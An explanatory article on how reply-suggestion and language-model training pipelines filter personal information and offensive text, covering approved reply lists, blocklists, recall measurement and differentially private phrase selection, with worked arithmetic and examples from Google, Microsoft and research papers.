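# Filtering reply and training text for personal information and offensive content: word and phrase lists and what they miss

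## What has to be filtered, and where the filters sit

Reply suggestion is a feature of mail and chat programs that offers users a few short answers to a message they have just received. When the user taps one, the program either sends it or puts it in a draft. The software learns from a response corpus, a large collection of messages and replies that real people wrote to each other. Microsoft prepared a corpus of over 100 million messages for Outlook. People put phone numbers, passwords, diagnoses, pet names and insults into their mail, and the software can end up suggesting some of these to a stranger. Developers therefore filter the text by searching for offensive language and personal information, meaning anything that identifies a person or is about an identifiable one, and removing or masking what they find. How much this filtering achieves depends a good deal on how the system produces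 its suggestions.

### One message, three suggestions

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the system that Google built for its Inbox mail app. In the paper's example, a message asks "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" and the user sees three suggestions under it: "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

A program can arrive at such sentences in two ways. In the ranking design, the developers fix a list of sentences in advance, the response set, and a model scores each sentence for how well it answers the message. The best scorers go on the screen. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, used a version of the scoring that is easy to follow. One network turns the message x into a row of numbers, the vector a. Another turns a candidate reply y into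 a vector b of the same length. The score is their dot product:

score(x, y) = a · b

The program scores a reply against a message by multiplying the matching numbers in their vectors and adding up the results. Training on real pairs raises the score of replies that people sent to a message and lowers the score of replies that belonged to other messages. Since the list of replies is fixed, the program can compute their vectors ahead of time. When a message comes in, the program computes its vector and searches for the replies that score highest against it.

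The generative design has no list. The model writes the reply word by word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the message and the words it has already written. For a reply of m words the probabilities multiply:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

After "Sure, I'll", the word "be" is likely and "bring" is less likely, and the choice affects everything after it. The finished sentence may be new, or it may repeat one that somebody wrote once in private.

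The type of network does not determine which design a product has. Google's 2016 model could write word by word, but Kannan and colleagues let it produce only sentences on an approved list. *A Dataset and Baselines for Multilingual Reply Suggestion* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) classes that system as generative. For filtering, it belongs with the rankers, because it could never show a sentence that was not on the list.

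### What a human reader can check

Zhang and colleagues built one model of each kind from Reddit comments. Their English response set has 36,997 sentences, and the system can show no others. One person spending ten seconds on each could read them all in about 103 hours, which is less than three working weeks.

Nobody can read every reply a generative model might write. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Nearly all of them are nonsense that the model would never write, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list or read, so developers can only check samples. If the model produces an appalling sentence once in a million replies, a test of 10,000 replies will miss it 99 times out of 100, but a service that writes a hundred million replies a day will produce it about a hundred times a day.

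A reader checking a response set approves each sentence in isolation, so an approved reply such as "Sure, I'll be there." can still be a cruel or absurd answer to some messages. The possible pairs of message and reply, like generated sentences, are impossible to list.

Some systems give up the fixed list because generated replies are often better. Human judges in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues preferred the generative model's suggestions more often than the ranking model's. When someone hoped a game would come out for the PS4, the generative model answered "I'm sure it'll be available for PS4 as well", while the best reply the ranking model could find on its list was "I'd play it." On other messages, the ranking model did better. When someone wrote enviously about free stickers missing from their own order, the generative model produced "I'm so sorry." three times in a row, while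 the ranking model picked "What did you order?" *Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply* (2023) still gave speed and control over the output as reasons to use a fixed list.

### The three places for a filter

A filter can work on the training text, on the response set or on the output.

Filtering the training text limits what the model can learn, so it is the natural defence against memorization, a model's ability to reproduce particular pieces of its training text. If one mailbox in the corpus contains "The door code is 4471", a model that has memorized the line may complete "The door code is" with the real digits. Researchers have extracted private details from trained language models in much this way. The usual remedy is scrubbing, which means removing or masking any personal information that a search detects. Kannan and colleagues, for example, replaced names, email addresses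 and phone numbers with placeholders before training. A ranking system needs this protection less because, even if its model has learned from the door code, the system cannot show the code unless somebody put that sentence on its list of replies.

Clean training text does not guarantee clean output. A generative model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, and it can repeat information from the message that was never in its training text. Filtering before training also cannot remove the details that Gmail, on eligible paid plans, now adds to its suggestions from the user's own mail. Google gives flight times and hotel booking codes as examples.

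A filter on the response set is the strongest of the three, but only the ranking design can use one. It prevents users from seeing any unapproved sentence, whatever the model has learned, but it doesn't control which message an approved sentence answers.

An output filter runs at the moment of suggestion, when it can examine both the message and the proposed reply. In a generative system, it is the only filter that can check the exact sentence the user is about to see. It can stop an insult that the model composed by itself, and it can compare the reply with the message and withhold a joke from someone who has just reported a death. Some systems put a similar filter before the model. Google's 2016 system, for example, offered no suggestions for mail on sensitive topics. Because an output filter has to decide immediately and without human help, anything it misses goes straight to the user.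 Personal details from the user's own mail make the decision harder, since blocking every booking code would break the Gmail feature, but allowing them all could let a code go to the wrong correspondent.

### Lists, classifiers and how to score them

The simplest filters work on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. For example, "thanks hon" is a 2-gram of words. A blocklist is a list of words or n-grams, and the program removes, masks or sends for review any text that contains one of them. If "thanks hon" is on the blocklist, the filter catches "Thanks hon, see you at six". An allowlist is a list of approved texts, and only those may appear. A response set is an allowlist of whole sentences. If it contains "Yes, I can." but not "Yes, I can, hon", the program cannot show the version with "hon".

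Each of these is a lexical filter, which decides by the words or characters in a text and not by its meaning. A rule that masks every run of ten digits is also a lexical filter, and it will mask a ten-digit order number as well as a phone number. A classifier is a trained model that scores a text for some property. It might give "Nobody would miss you" a score of 0.93 for offensiveness, although none of those words would be on a blocklist. The developers choose the score above which the filter rejects a text.

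Where a filter is used depends partly on how fast it can process text. Zhang and colleagues had two toxicity classifiers, their own and Perspective API, a public service that allowed them one query per second. They ran their own classifier on everything and dropped any pair that scored above 0.9. They used Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5, only on the English response set and the English validation and test data. At one query per second, the response set takes about ten hours, but the 39 million English training pairs would have taken well over a year.

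Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of bad items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. If a corpus contains 200 offensive replies and a filter flags 150 replies, 120 of them offensive, the filter's recall is 120 out of 200, or 60 percent, and its precision is 120 out of 150, or 80 percent. Recall takes more work to measure than precision, because someone can check precision by reading only the flagged items, while the missed items are scattered through everything the filter let pass.

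A random sample of the text left after filtering can show roughly how much toxic text remains, but it does not by itself measure recall, the share of toxic text that the filter caught. Zhang and colleagues removed about one percent of their examples as toxic, found nothing toxic in 300 random examples from the rest, and took this as confirmation that their method had high recall. At 95 percent confidence, however, zero in 300 is compatible with up to one percent of the remaining text being toxic. If all the removed examples were toxic and nearly as many toxic ones stayed in, the filter caught only about half. Recall may have been excellent, but this test could not establish that. In a corpus of 48.75 million English pairs, one percent is nearly half a million exchanges.

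### Two harms, with different victims

Personal information harms the person it is about, who may be neither the sender nor the recipient of the message and may never find out. Offensive text harms the recipient who reads it, or the sender who taps it without looking closely. Microsoft explains that selecting a suggested reply in Teams sends it immediately. Google Messages also sends on a tap by default, although Android Authority's *Google Messages finally rolls out a better way to use Smart Replies* (2026) reported in June that users can now switch on a "Tap to draft" setting and review the reply first. A reply can also embarrass the sender without being vulgar. Kannan and colleagues worried about "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", which no list of swear words would catch.

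A filter that works well on personal information can be useless against offensive text, and the reverse is also true. A pattern that matches phone numbers won't catch insults, and a list of insults won't catch "Maria's biopsy is on Tuesday". A rule that keeps only sentences many different people have written will remove most private facts, because few people share them, but it will keep popular insults. Masking also works better on personal information. If a placeholder replaces the number in "Call me on 555 0142", the sentence is harmless and the model can still learn from it how people reply. If a placeholder replaces the noun in "You are such an idiot", any reader can fill the gap. A single recall figure for a whole filtering process therefore means little, and evaluators need separate figures for personal information and offensive text.

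### Which products still use a list

Gmail's suggestions began as a ranking system. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, described a model that compares vectors instead of writing word by word. Google has since switched to generating replies. Its *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) announced longer suggestions, written by its large language model Gemini, that draw on the whole email thread. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* presented Suggested Replies as an update to Smart Replies, with drafts that imitate the user's tone. Barnes (2026), in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*, dates that announcement to January 2026. The feature works only in English. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, people with paid plans can use it worldwide, and people with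 free personal accounts can use it only in the United States.

Google's chat products also generate replies. In Google Messages, the experimental Magic Compose feature suggests replies with Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone itself. According to Google's *Draft messages with Magic Compose*, the feature uses the 20 previous messages as context. A menu on the Pixel Watch lets its owner choose between "AI generated" replies, which come from Gemini Nano or from models based on Google's open Gemma family, and "Basic" ones, which Google describes as pre-written replies such as "Yes" or "No".

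Microsoft offers both short suggested replies and drafts written by its assistant, Copilot. Outlook still shows three suggested replies, in 22 languages counting both forms of written Chinese, and Teams has suggested replies too. In its help pages, Microsoft attributes the Outlook suggestions to "a machine learning model", which could either choose replies from a fixed list or write new ones. The best evidence for a fixed list is an undated engineering account in which Microsoft describes how it builds the response set. Software keeps only short, popular replies whose form shows no personal information, an algorithm with a mathematical privacy guarantee narrows them further, and people then curate what remains. The 2026 product probably still works this way. Copilot clearly does not. According to Microsoft, the user picks a theme under "Copilot suggested drafts" in the new Outlook, and Copilot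 writes the reply by combining large language models with the user's Outlook data.

Systems that generate replies have no response set, which was the only place where a person could read everything in advance. Developers can still filter the training text and the output. Google's help page for Suggested Replies does not describe any check on the finished sentence, though Google may well run one. Google warns there that Gemini features may suggest "inaccurate or inappropriate information" and asks users to report any suggestion they feel is unsafe.

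## Building a list of approved replies

A mail program needs a great many sentences in its response set, so developers collect them from the response corpus instead of writing them themselves. Google's Smart Reply generated about 12,900 different suggestions a day in 2016, and Kannan and colleagues concluded from its usage figures that five or ten canned responses would not be enough. Because the collected sentences come from other people's private mail, developers have to count, sort and read them in several rounds to produce a list suitable to show to strangers.

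### Google's Smart Reply

Google's software first normalized the text. It discarded non-English messages, split the rest into sentences, and deleted quoted originals, forwarded messages, greetings such as "Hi John" and closings such as "Best regards, Mary". It replaced names, phone numbers, web addresses and rare words with placeholders. These steps remove personal information and make sentences easier to count, because "See you then" counts as the same sentence whether Mary or Tom signed it. The resulting training data contained 238 million messages, about 85 million of which had a reply.

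Google then kept only the few million most frequent anonymized sentences. A frequency cutoff alone removes many replies. In a random sample of 10 million replies of at most ten words and punctuation marks, more than 40 percent occurred only once. Those would include most door codes and diagnoses, along with much of the detail that makes replies specific.

Many of the remaining sentences were near duplicates. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, ignored modifiers, so "Thanks for your kind update." and "Thanks for the status update." were treated as the same sentence. To sort the sentences by intent, people defined about 100 clusters, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and gave each three to five example replies. The software linked every sentence to the short word sequences it contained and spread the labels along these links. A sentence that shared "thanks for" with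 a labelled example became more likely to be labelled "thanks", and so did the sentences linked to it. After five rounds, the software picked 100 unlabelled replies at random, treated each as a possible new cluster and repeated the process until no new clusters appeared. This found up to five times as many clusters as people had defined. If a sentence's best label still had a low score, the software dropped the label.

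Human raters checked the best-scoring members of each cluster. They saw a reply, the name of its cluster and a few examples, and judged whether the reply belonged there. This checks meaning but can miss tone. A rater who sees "thanks hon!" under "thanks" should say yes, even though Kannan and colleagues did not want to show that reply. They describe no separate question about tone, which anyone copying the method should add.

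When a message arrives, the model can build only approved sentences. Google stored them in a trie, a tree in which sentences with the same opening share a branch. The model searches it word by word, keeping a small number of promising openings at each step. If "Sure, I'll be there." is the only approved sentence that begins with "Sure, I'll", the next word has to be "be", even if the model gives "bring" a higher probability. With 16 openings kept at each step, the search found the same best reply as scoring every sentence on the list 93 percent of the time, and with 128 openings, 99 percent. The search is also fast, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of approved sentences.

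Kannan and colleagues thought that if Google barred the model from using certain words, instead of building a list of approved replies, this might deal with profanity and misspellings but not with the many ways people can phrase an offensive statement. One of their examples, "Leave me alone", consists of three harmless words, and barring any of them would also rule out useful replies such as "Leave it with me" or "I can manage alone". In another, "your the best!", every word is spelled correctly and only the combination is wrong. With a list of approved sentences, nobody has to foresee the bad combinations.

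### Microsoft's suggested replies

Microsoft's process is similar, but it has a stricter privacy step after software selects short, popular replies and before curators review them. Microsoft's *Assistive AI Makes Replying Easier* describes this step as differentially private, meaning that there is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. The limit is set by two numbers, ε, which is 4 in Microsoft's process, and δ, which is below 10⁻⁷. The replies leave the closed system that holds customers' mail only after this step. Curators then check that each one is generic, grammatical and free of offensive, inappropriate or biased content.

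Private sentences need to be filtered out before curators read the candidate replies. The curators are strangers to the people who wrote the messages, so a private sentence that reaches them has already leaked, even if they delete it at once. For the same purpose, Google allowed engineers to inspect only anonymized sentences that occurred across many users. Kannan and colleagues do not say how many users a sentence had to come from, and they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

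### A list that customers edit, and one that anyone can download

Google also sells companies a service called Agent Assist, which suggests replies to human agents while they chat with customers. The company uploads at least 30,000 past conversations, and training produces a model and an allowlist of replies from those conversations. According to Google's documentation, the company can export the allowlist as a spreadsheet file, edit it and load it back. Only replies on the list can appear on an agent's screen.

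A company can reliably block a reply by deleting it from the list, but a reply it rewrites may hardly ever appear, because the model learned to match the old meaning. Google therefore advises companies to correct only spelling and grammar, and warns that newly written replies are also less likely to appear.

Google also leaves part of the privacy work to the company. The service tries to redact all personal information in the uploaded text, but Google tells customers who need to be sure of this to redact the text themselves before uploading it, using placeholders such as "REDACTED_NAME", and to remove any data collected from children.

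Researchers without a mail service can use the public dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from Reddit. It includes a response set of 30,000 to 50,000 frequent replies for each of ten languages. English replies had to appear at least twenty times, but not from different people, so a notice that one automated account posted twenty times would qualify.

In the other nine languages, too few replies reached twenty appearances, so the researchers added machine translations of the English list. Some of the Italian replies may therefore be sentences that no Italian wrote. An English reply's twenty appearances are also no evidence about the tone of its translation, since the translator has to choose between a familiar and a formal "you" where English has only one. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the dataset directly in production systems, because their filters are imperfect and may have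 left in biased or toxic content.

### Counting people instead of sentences

A frequency threshold protects privacy only if it counts distinct users. One salesperson may send "My direct line is 555 0142" five hundred times. A rule that at least five different people must have written a sentence keeps the phone number off the list.

Even this rule can leak private information. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Anna has told anyone by mail that she is leaving her husband. The attacker guesses her wording, sends that sentence from four accounts and waits to see whether it appears on the list. If it does, a fifth person must have written it. A curator would probably delete this sentence, but would have to read it first.

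The remedy is to add random noise to the counts, so that nobody can tell from the list whether a sentence had four writers or five. The method comes from work on search logs. In 2006 AOL published its users' searches with random numbers in place of usernames, and within days a reporter had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Three years later, *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues) showed how to publish the frequent queries with a proof of privacy. *Differentially Private Set Union* (Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further at Microsoft, where one intended use was suggesting email replies.

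The proof has to satisfy the definition of differential privacy. Take any two corpora, D and D′, that differ only in the text of one user. For every set S of possible outputs, the algorithm A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If Anna's mail is in D but not in D′, the inequality means that any result is at most e^ε times as likely with her mail as without it, apart from a small extra probability δ. The δ is unavoidable here because a sentence that only Anna wrote has zero probability of coming out of a corpus without her mail, and any multiple of zero is still zero. The δ must therefore cover the whole probability that the sentence comes out when her mail is included.

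To meet the definition, the program keeps a limited number of sentences from each user, counts how many users each sentence came from, adds noise to every count, and releases the sentences whose noisy count exceeds a threshold T.

The arithmetic is simplest when each user contributes one sentence. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and exceeds a positive number x with probability ½e^(−εx) when its scale is 1/ε. A sentence that only Anna wrote has a count of 1, so it needs noise of more than T − 1 to get out. Setting the chance of that equal to δ gives the threshold:

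½e^(−ε(T − 1)) = δ, and therefore T = 1 + ln(1/2δ)/ε

With Microsoft's values, 1/2δ is 5 million, its natural logarithm is 15.4, and T is 1 + 15.4/4, or about 4.9 users. The chance of release depends on the number of writers as follows.

| Users who wrote the sentence | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 183,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 6 | 99.5% |

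A sentence exactly at the threshold would pass half the time. Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, derives the best possible rule for cases where each user contributes one item. This rule releases every item with the highest probability that ε and δ allow, and it would pass a sentence with five writers about 91 percent of the time.

The table also shows that ε = 4 is a loose setting. Below the threshold, each additional writer makes release e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. The attacker with four accounts will see the sentence 1.6 percent of the time if Anna did not write it and 72 percent of the time if she did. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Anna wrote it would be 98 percent sure after seeing it on the list. The guarantee is much stronger in the ordinary case, where nobody has planted copies and Anna's sentence has a one in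 ten million chance of being released. A stricter ε of 1 would limit the factor to 2.7 but raise the threshold to about 16 users.

There is no fixed rule for choosing δ, but Korolova and colleagues suggest comparing it with one divided by the number of users. If 100 million people each contribute one sentence that nobody else wrote, a δ of 10⁻⁷ lets about ten of those sentences through.

### The price of hearing more from each person

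People write more than one sentence, and a cap of one throws most of the corpus away. Without any cap, however, a single prolific writer could influence the list without limit. Raising the cap to ten has two effects on the arithmetic. One person can now change ten counts, so the noise has to be ten times as wide, and a person with ten unique sentences has ten chances of a leak. The threshold becomes

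T = 1 + (10/ε) × ln(10/2δ)

which is about 45 users at the same ε and δ. If the program counted appearances instead of people, as Korolova and colleagues did for search queries, one person could spend all ten on the same sentence, and the threshold would be about 54. *Assistive AI Makes Replying Easier* gives ε and δ but no cap, so readers cannot work out how many people stand behind an Outlook suggestion.

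Plain counting puts people who write little at a disadvantage. Someone with only one sentence changes one count, but the noise is as large as if everyone had contributed ten. Gopi and colleagues describe a fairer version in which each user has a weight of 1 to divide among their sentences. The threshold then stays at 4.9 units of weight. A sentence can reach it if five people contribute that sentence and nothing else, or if 49 people include it among ten sentences each.

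This still wastes weight on sentences such as "Thank you.", which get far more weight than they need to pass. Gopi and colleagues therefore process users one after another and stop adding to a sentence once it is safely above the threshold, so that the remaining weight goes to rarer ones. But if every user gave all their weight to whichever sentence was closest to passing, removing one user could change the choices of everyone after them, and the noise would no longer hide that user. Gopi and colleagues prove that their own rules keep one person's total effect within the limit.

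Processing users one at a time is slow for very large corpora. *Securing private data at scale with differentially private partition selection* (Chen and Zadimoghaddam, 2025) describes a Google Research algorithm that redistributes the excess weight in parallel. On a web collection of nearly 800 billion entries, the words it released accounted for 97 percent of the entries.

None of these methods guarantees a minimum number of writers. In the table, a sentence with four writers passes 1.6 percent of the time, so about 16,000 out of a million such sentences would get on the list. An organization may require every released item to come from at least, say, ten people. *DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a database library that enforces such a rule by checking the exact count against one threshold and the noisy count against another. The same two checks would work for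 replies.

### Longer phrases from shorter ones

Some systems need phrases as well as whole sentences, for example to complete what a user has started to type. Treating every n-gram as a separate item works badly, because the number of different n-grams grows rapidly with their length and each user's weight is divided among too many of them. *Differentially Private n-gram Extraction* (Kim, Gopi and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a popular phrase consists of popular shorter phrases.

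The algorithm starts with single words and releases those that pass a noisy threshold. It then considers a 2-gram only if both of its words were released, a 3-gram only if both of its 2-grams were, and so on. For example, "see you at six" is a candidate only if the list already contains "see you at" and "you at six". Users give weight only to candidates. If one mailbox contains "The door code is 4471" and nobody else has written 4471, the number will almost certainly fail at the first step, which keeps it out of all longer phrases.

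In each round the noise follows a normal distribution, and every round uses up part of the privacy allowance. If σₖ is the width of the noise in round k, the T rounds together protect users as well as a single round with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_T²

Less noise in the later rounds yields more long phrases, but the earlier rounds then need more noise to compensate.

The algorithm also produces some phrases that nobody wrote. It has to add noise to the count of every candidate, including those with a count of zero, since leaving these out would reveal which candidates occur in the corpus. The noise then pushes a few of the zero counts above the threshold. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds for longer phrases so that the expected share of invented ones was at most one percent. This is a minor problem for a reply system, but common words can combine into an insult that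 appears nowhere in the mail.

In the experiment on Reddit posts, with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the step-by-step method released 9,019 eight-word phrases. The older method released only 329, even though it used its whole privacy allowance on that length. When it used the whole allowance on single words, the older method did better, releasing 44,635 against 16,173, so the gain is limited to longer phrases.

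Length is a problem for other designs too. Apple looks for popular requests to its custom emoji feature by checking whether a given fragment has appeared on users' devices, and each device sometimes answers at random. Because of this noise, hundreds of people have to use a term before Apple can discover it. Apple found this approach ineffective for longer sentences and whole emails, so for those it writes artificial messages, and the devices report, again with noise, which one is closest to the user's real mail.

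### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy protects the people who write the sentences, but not the people they write about. Suppose a factory manager called Martin has a heart attack, and 300 colleagues answer the announcement with "I hope Martin recovers from the heart attack." Removing Martin's mailbox from the corpus changes nothing, and removing any one colleague's leaves 299 others, so the sentence easily clears a threshold of 5 or 45. Kim and colleagues report that their algorithm released 90 percent of the six- to eight-word phrases that appeared at least 100 times, as it is meant to.

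A search for names would probably catch "Martin" but not "I hope the plant manager's heart is better", so the curators would have to catch that one. Shared secrets pass for the same reason as shared gossip, and popular insults pass too. If fifty people in an office have told visitors that the door code is 4471, for example, the method treats the code as common knowledge.

The guarantee also weakens each time developers rebuild the list from the same users' mail. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε and δ add up, so twelve monthly lists at ε = 4 come to ε = 48 after a year. A factor of e⁴⁸ gives effectively no protection. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but someone still has to track it. Matsumoto and colleagues built a running tally into their library and note that it resets to zero whenever the program restarts, unless the operator stores it elsewhere.

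The numbers apply only to the list. The model that ranks the replies was also trained on the rest of the corpus, and protecting that text would require a separate procedure, differentially private training.

### What an approved list costs

In Google's user studies, people found suggestions most useful when they were highly specific to the message. A frequency threshold favors general replies instead, because a sentence that many people have sent usually fits many messages. Google tried to correct for this by lowering the scores of replies that suit almost anything, which moved "Yes!" out of the top ten for a meeting invitation. But scoring only reorders the replies on the list; it can't add more specific ones. When a Reddit user asked which model of motorcycle was in a picture, the ranking model built by Zhang and colleagues selected "Delta.", while their generative model produced a reply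 that at least named a motorcycle, "It's a Softail, but I'm not sure what model it is."

The released list also loses coverage, which Dick, Joseph and Raman (2026) measure in *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery* as missing mass, the share of everything users contributed that the list leaves out. If sentence x has N(x) writers and these counts add up to N, the missing mass is the sum of N(x)/N over the sentences not on the list. Leaving out a common sentence such as "Thank you." therefore adds far more to the missing mass than leaving out a sentence with six writers.

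In the worst case, every user contributes a single sentence that nobody else wrote. Each sentence then has at most a δ chance of being released, so the expected missing mass is at least 1 − δ, which is nearly everything. Dick and colleagues show that this holds for any differentially private method that releases only items from the data. Less is lost on real text because a few items account for much of the total. This is especially true of single words, which is why Chen and Zadimoghaddam could reach 97 percent. Whole sentences repeat much less, so a list of replies probably won't reach a similar figure.

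Agent Assist lets a company measure the loss directly. The company provides at least 1,000 conversations that were not in the model's training data, and Google reports what percentage of the agents' real messages the allowlist covers. Google also reports recall, the percentage of messages that are both on the list and among the top three suggestions. This is a different measure from a filter's recall, and a high value does not show that the list is free of personal information or offensive content. If coverage is 30 percent, agents will have to type or adapt the other 70 percent of their messages, however well the model performs.

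A limited list can still be useful. Google's Smart Reply offered suggestions for only about 11 percent of messages but helped write 10 percent of all mobile replies in Inbox. However, some groups lose more of their replies than others. Zhang and colleagues had 48.75 million English message pairs and only 736,296 Italian ones, so the same threshold of twenty removed a far larger share of the Italian replies. A threshold of 45 users likewise removes more of the replies written in dialect, professional jargon or the language of small communities, leaving the people who write that way with suggestions that sound like everyone else's.

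## Making and running a blocklist for offensive language

Unlike an approved list, a blocklist lets every sentence through unless it contains a listed word or phrase. It is quick to set up, takes almost no computation to run and needs no training data, so developers often try it first. It misses abuse that contains no listed term and removes harmless text that uses one. Building the list carefully can reduce these mistaken removals, which researchers have measured in some detail on web text.

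### Where the entries come from

Developers can start from a public list. One of the most widely used is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which contains slurs as well as words like "porn" and "sex". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), it was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. A false alarm there does little harm, because the user can finish typing the word. Google later applied the same list to C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages for training language models, where each false alarm deleted a whole page. Another public list, from the slur database Hatebase, concentrates on racist and misogynist terms and, like the first, was not made for office mail.

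Blocklist entries that suit the product come from user reports and reviewers. When a curator rejects "Thanks babe, you're a star", blocking the whole sentence achieves little, since hardly anyone will write that exact sentence again. Someone has to work out which words caused the offence and whether they would make other sentences offensive too. In this case, the useful entry is "thanks babe", or perhaps just "babe".

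A language model can also propose entries. To keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a training corpus, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, then asked it about each term again on its own. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in a labelled collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms.

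A similar test works for insults. Before adding an entry, a developer can search a sample of the corpus for it, read fifty matches and count how many deserve removal. Without this check, a list can flag harmless text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied a version of the Hatebase list that other researchers had refined on a corpus of hate speech to web sentences that mention real people. Its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Both phrases may well be common in hateful posts, but they are also common in harmless text, such as wedding announcements and wine lists.

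Entries also differ in severity, so it helps to sort them into tiers. The first tier holds slurs and sexual insults that have almost no innocent use in a message, and the program can remove these automatically. Words with ordinary uses, such as "ass" and "sex", belong in a second tier, and sentences containing them go to a person for review. A third tier can hold words such as "hon" and "babe", which do no harm in a training corpus but shouldn't appear in a suggested reply to a stranger. Even the first tier will produce some mistakes, because people quote slurs when they complain about them, and members of a group sometimes use a reclaimed slur among themselves.

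### Matching words

A program that searches for the exact string "idiot" will miss "IDIOT", "idiooot", "1d10t" and "i d i o t". To catch these variants, the program normalizes a copy of the text and searches that, leaving the original unchanged. Normalization changes capitals to lower case, replaces accented and look-alike characters with plain ones, turns digits into the letters they resemble, shortens runs of repeated letters and joins words spelled with spaces between the letters.

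Each of these steps creates false matches. Putting text in lower case makes the name Dick match "dick", which was among the five most frequent matches for the C4 list in the test by Stranisci and Hardmeier. Presumably some of those matches were names. Turning 4 into "a" and 5 into "s" changes "room 455" into "room ass". Removing the spaces from "the pen is on your desk" creates a match for "penis". Shortening every repeated letter to one changes "ass" into "as", so the filter either misses "ass" or flags every "as". A reasonable compromise is to ignore case and accents for every entry, and to apply the more aggressive steps only to the first tier.

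The program can look for an entry as a whole word or as a substring, which may be inside a longer word. A substring search for "ass" flags harmless words such as "class", "pass" and "assistant", and so flags many ordinary messages. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 1996 AOL's filter stopped the town's residents from registering accounts. Whole-word matching avoids this problem but misses "dumbass" and "idiots" unless the list contains those forms. In English, it usually works best to list whole words with their inflections and use a wildcard where it is safe, such as "idiot*", which also catches "idiotic". Whole-word matching misses more in German, which joins words into long compounds. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so the program has to split the text into words first or accept substring matches.

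The developer can add exceptions, such as "Dick Cheney" or "sex education", for the false matches that remain. An exception should cancel only the match inside it, because otherwise "Sex education starts at nine, you ass" would pass. The program therefore marks the text that each exception covers and ignores listed words only there.

Longer entries generally make fewer false matches but miss more variants. Blocking the single word "alone" would remove too many harmless sentences. The 3-gram "leave me alone" avoids this but misses "leave us alone" and "leave me the hell alone". Allowing one or two extra words in the middle catches the second variant. Single words therefore suit the first tier, and phrases suit words that are offensive only in combination. Adding entries does not slow the search much, since standard algorithms look for all of them in a single pass through the text.

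### One list per language, and its upkeep

Every language needs its own list, because an obscenity in one may be an ordinary word in another. "Mötet är slut" is Swedish for "The meeting is over", and a filter using an English list would delete it. People also mix languages, so a filter for Indonesian messages may need some English entries. Adding only the first tier of the second language's list limits false matches.

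Comparing how much each list removes can reveal a faulty one. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, filtered film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean for profanity, insults and slurs in those languages and English, and for personal information. The filter removed 188 of 3,000 examples, 185 of them for offensive content. Each of the six language pairs started with 500 examples, but the filter removed 60 from the Bengali–Indonesian pair and one from the Arabic–Korean pair. The dialogue may differ that much, or one list may contain ordinary words, or another may be too short. Someone who speaks the language could find out by reading a few dozen matches and a few dozen sentences that passed.

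Lists go out of date as people invent insults and old words change their meaning. Lists of websites change even faster. The UT1 blocklists, which schools use to control internet access, have an adult section with about 3.7 million records. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated programs both contribute entries, and the maintainer updates the lists two or three times a week. A word list needs less work, but someone still has to be responsible for it, record why each entry is there and test every change. Testing with a fixed set of sentences that the filter must allow or block will catch most mistakes. Counting the matches for each entry also helps. If one entry suddenly accounts for a tenth of all matches, the reason may be a new product or colleague whose name matches it.

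After updating the blocklist, developers can rerun it over a response set in seconds. A generative model that has already learned from the old corpus is harder to correct, because a new entry can only filter its output until developers retrain the model.

### What to do with a match

The program can remove just the sentence that contains a listed word, but in a response corpus it usually makes more sense to remove the whole message–reply pair, since the model learns nothing from a message without its reply. If the list contains "breast", a filter that checks both messages and replies will discard "I've been diagnosed with breast cancer" along with the kind reply to it, leaving the model fewer examples of how to respond to such news. If the model learns to produce only the replies, developers can filter those strictly and be more lenient with the messages.

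Some developers remove the entire document or conversation. Haznitrama and Oh dropped a whole multi-turn conversation for one match, and dropped it for every translation system, so that they compared all systems on the same material. Removing whole documents is cautious, since an offensive passage may have others near it, but it wrongly removes long documents more often than short ones. Suppose a list wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless sentences. If these errors are independent, a document with 50 harmless sentences passes the filter with probability 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 percent, so the filter removes about 22 percent of such documents.

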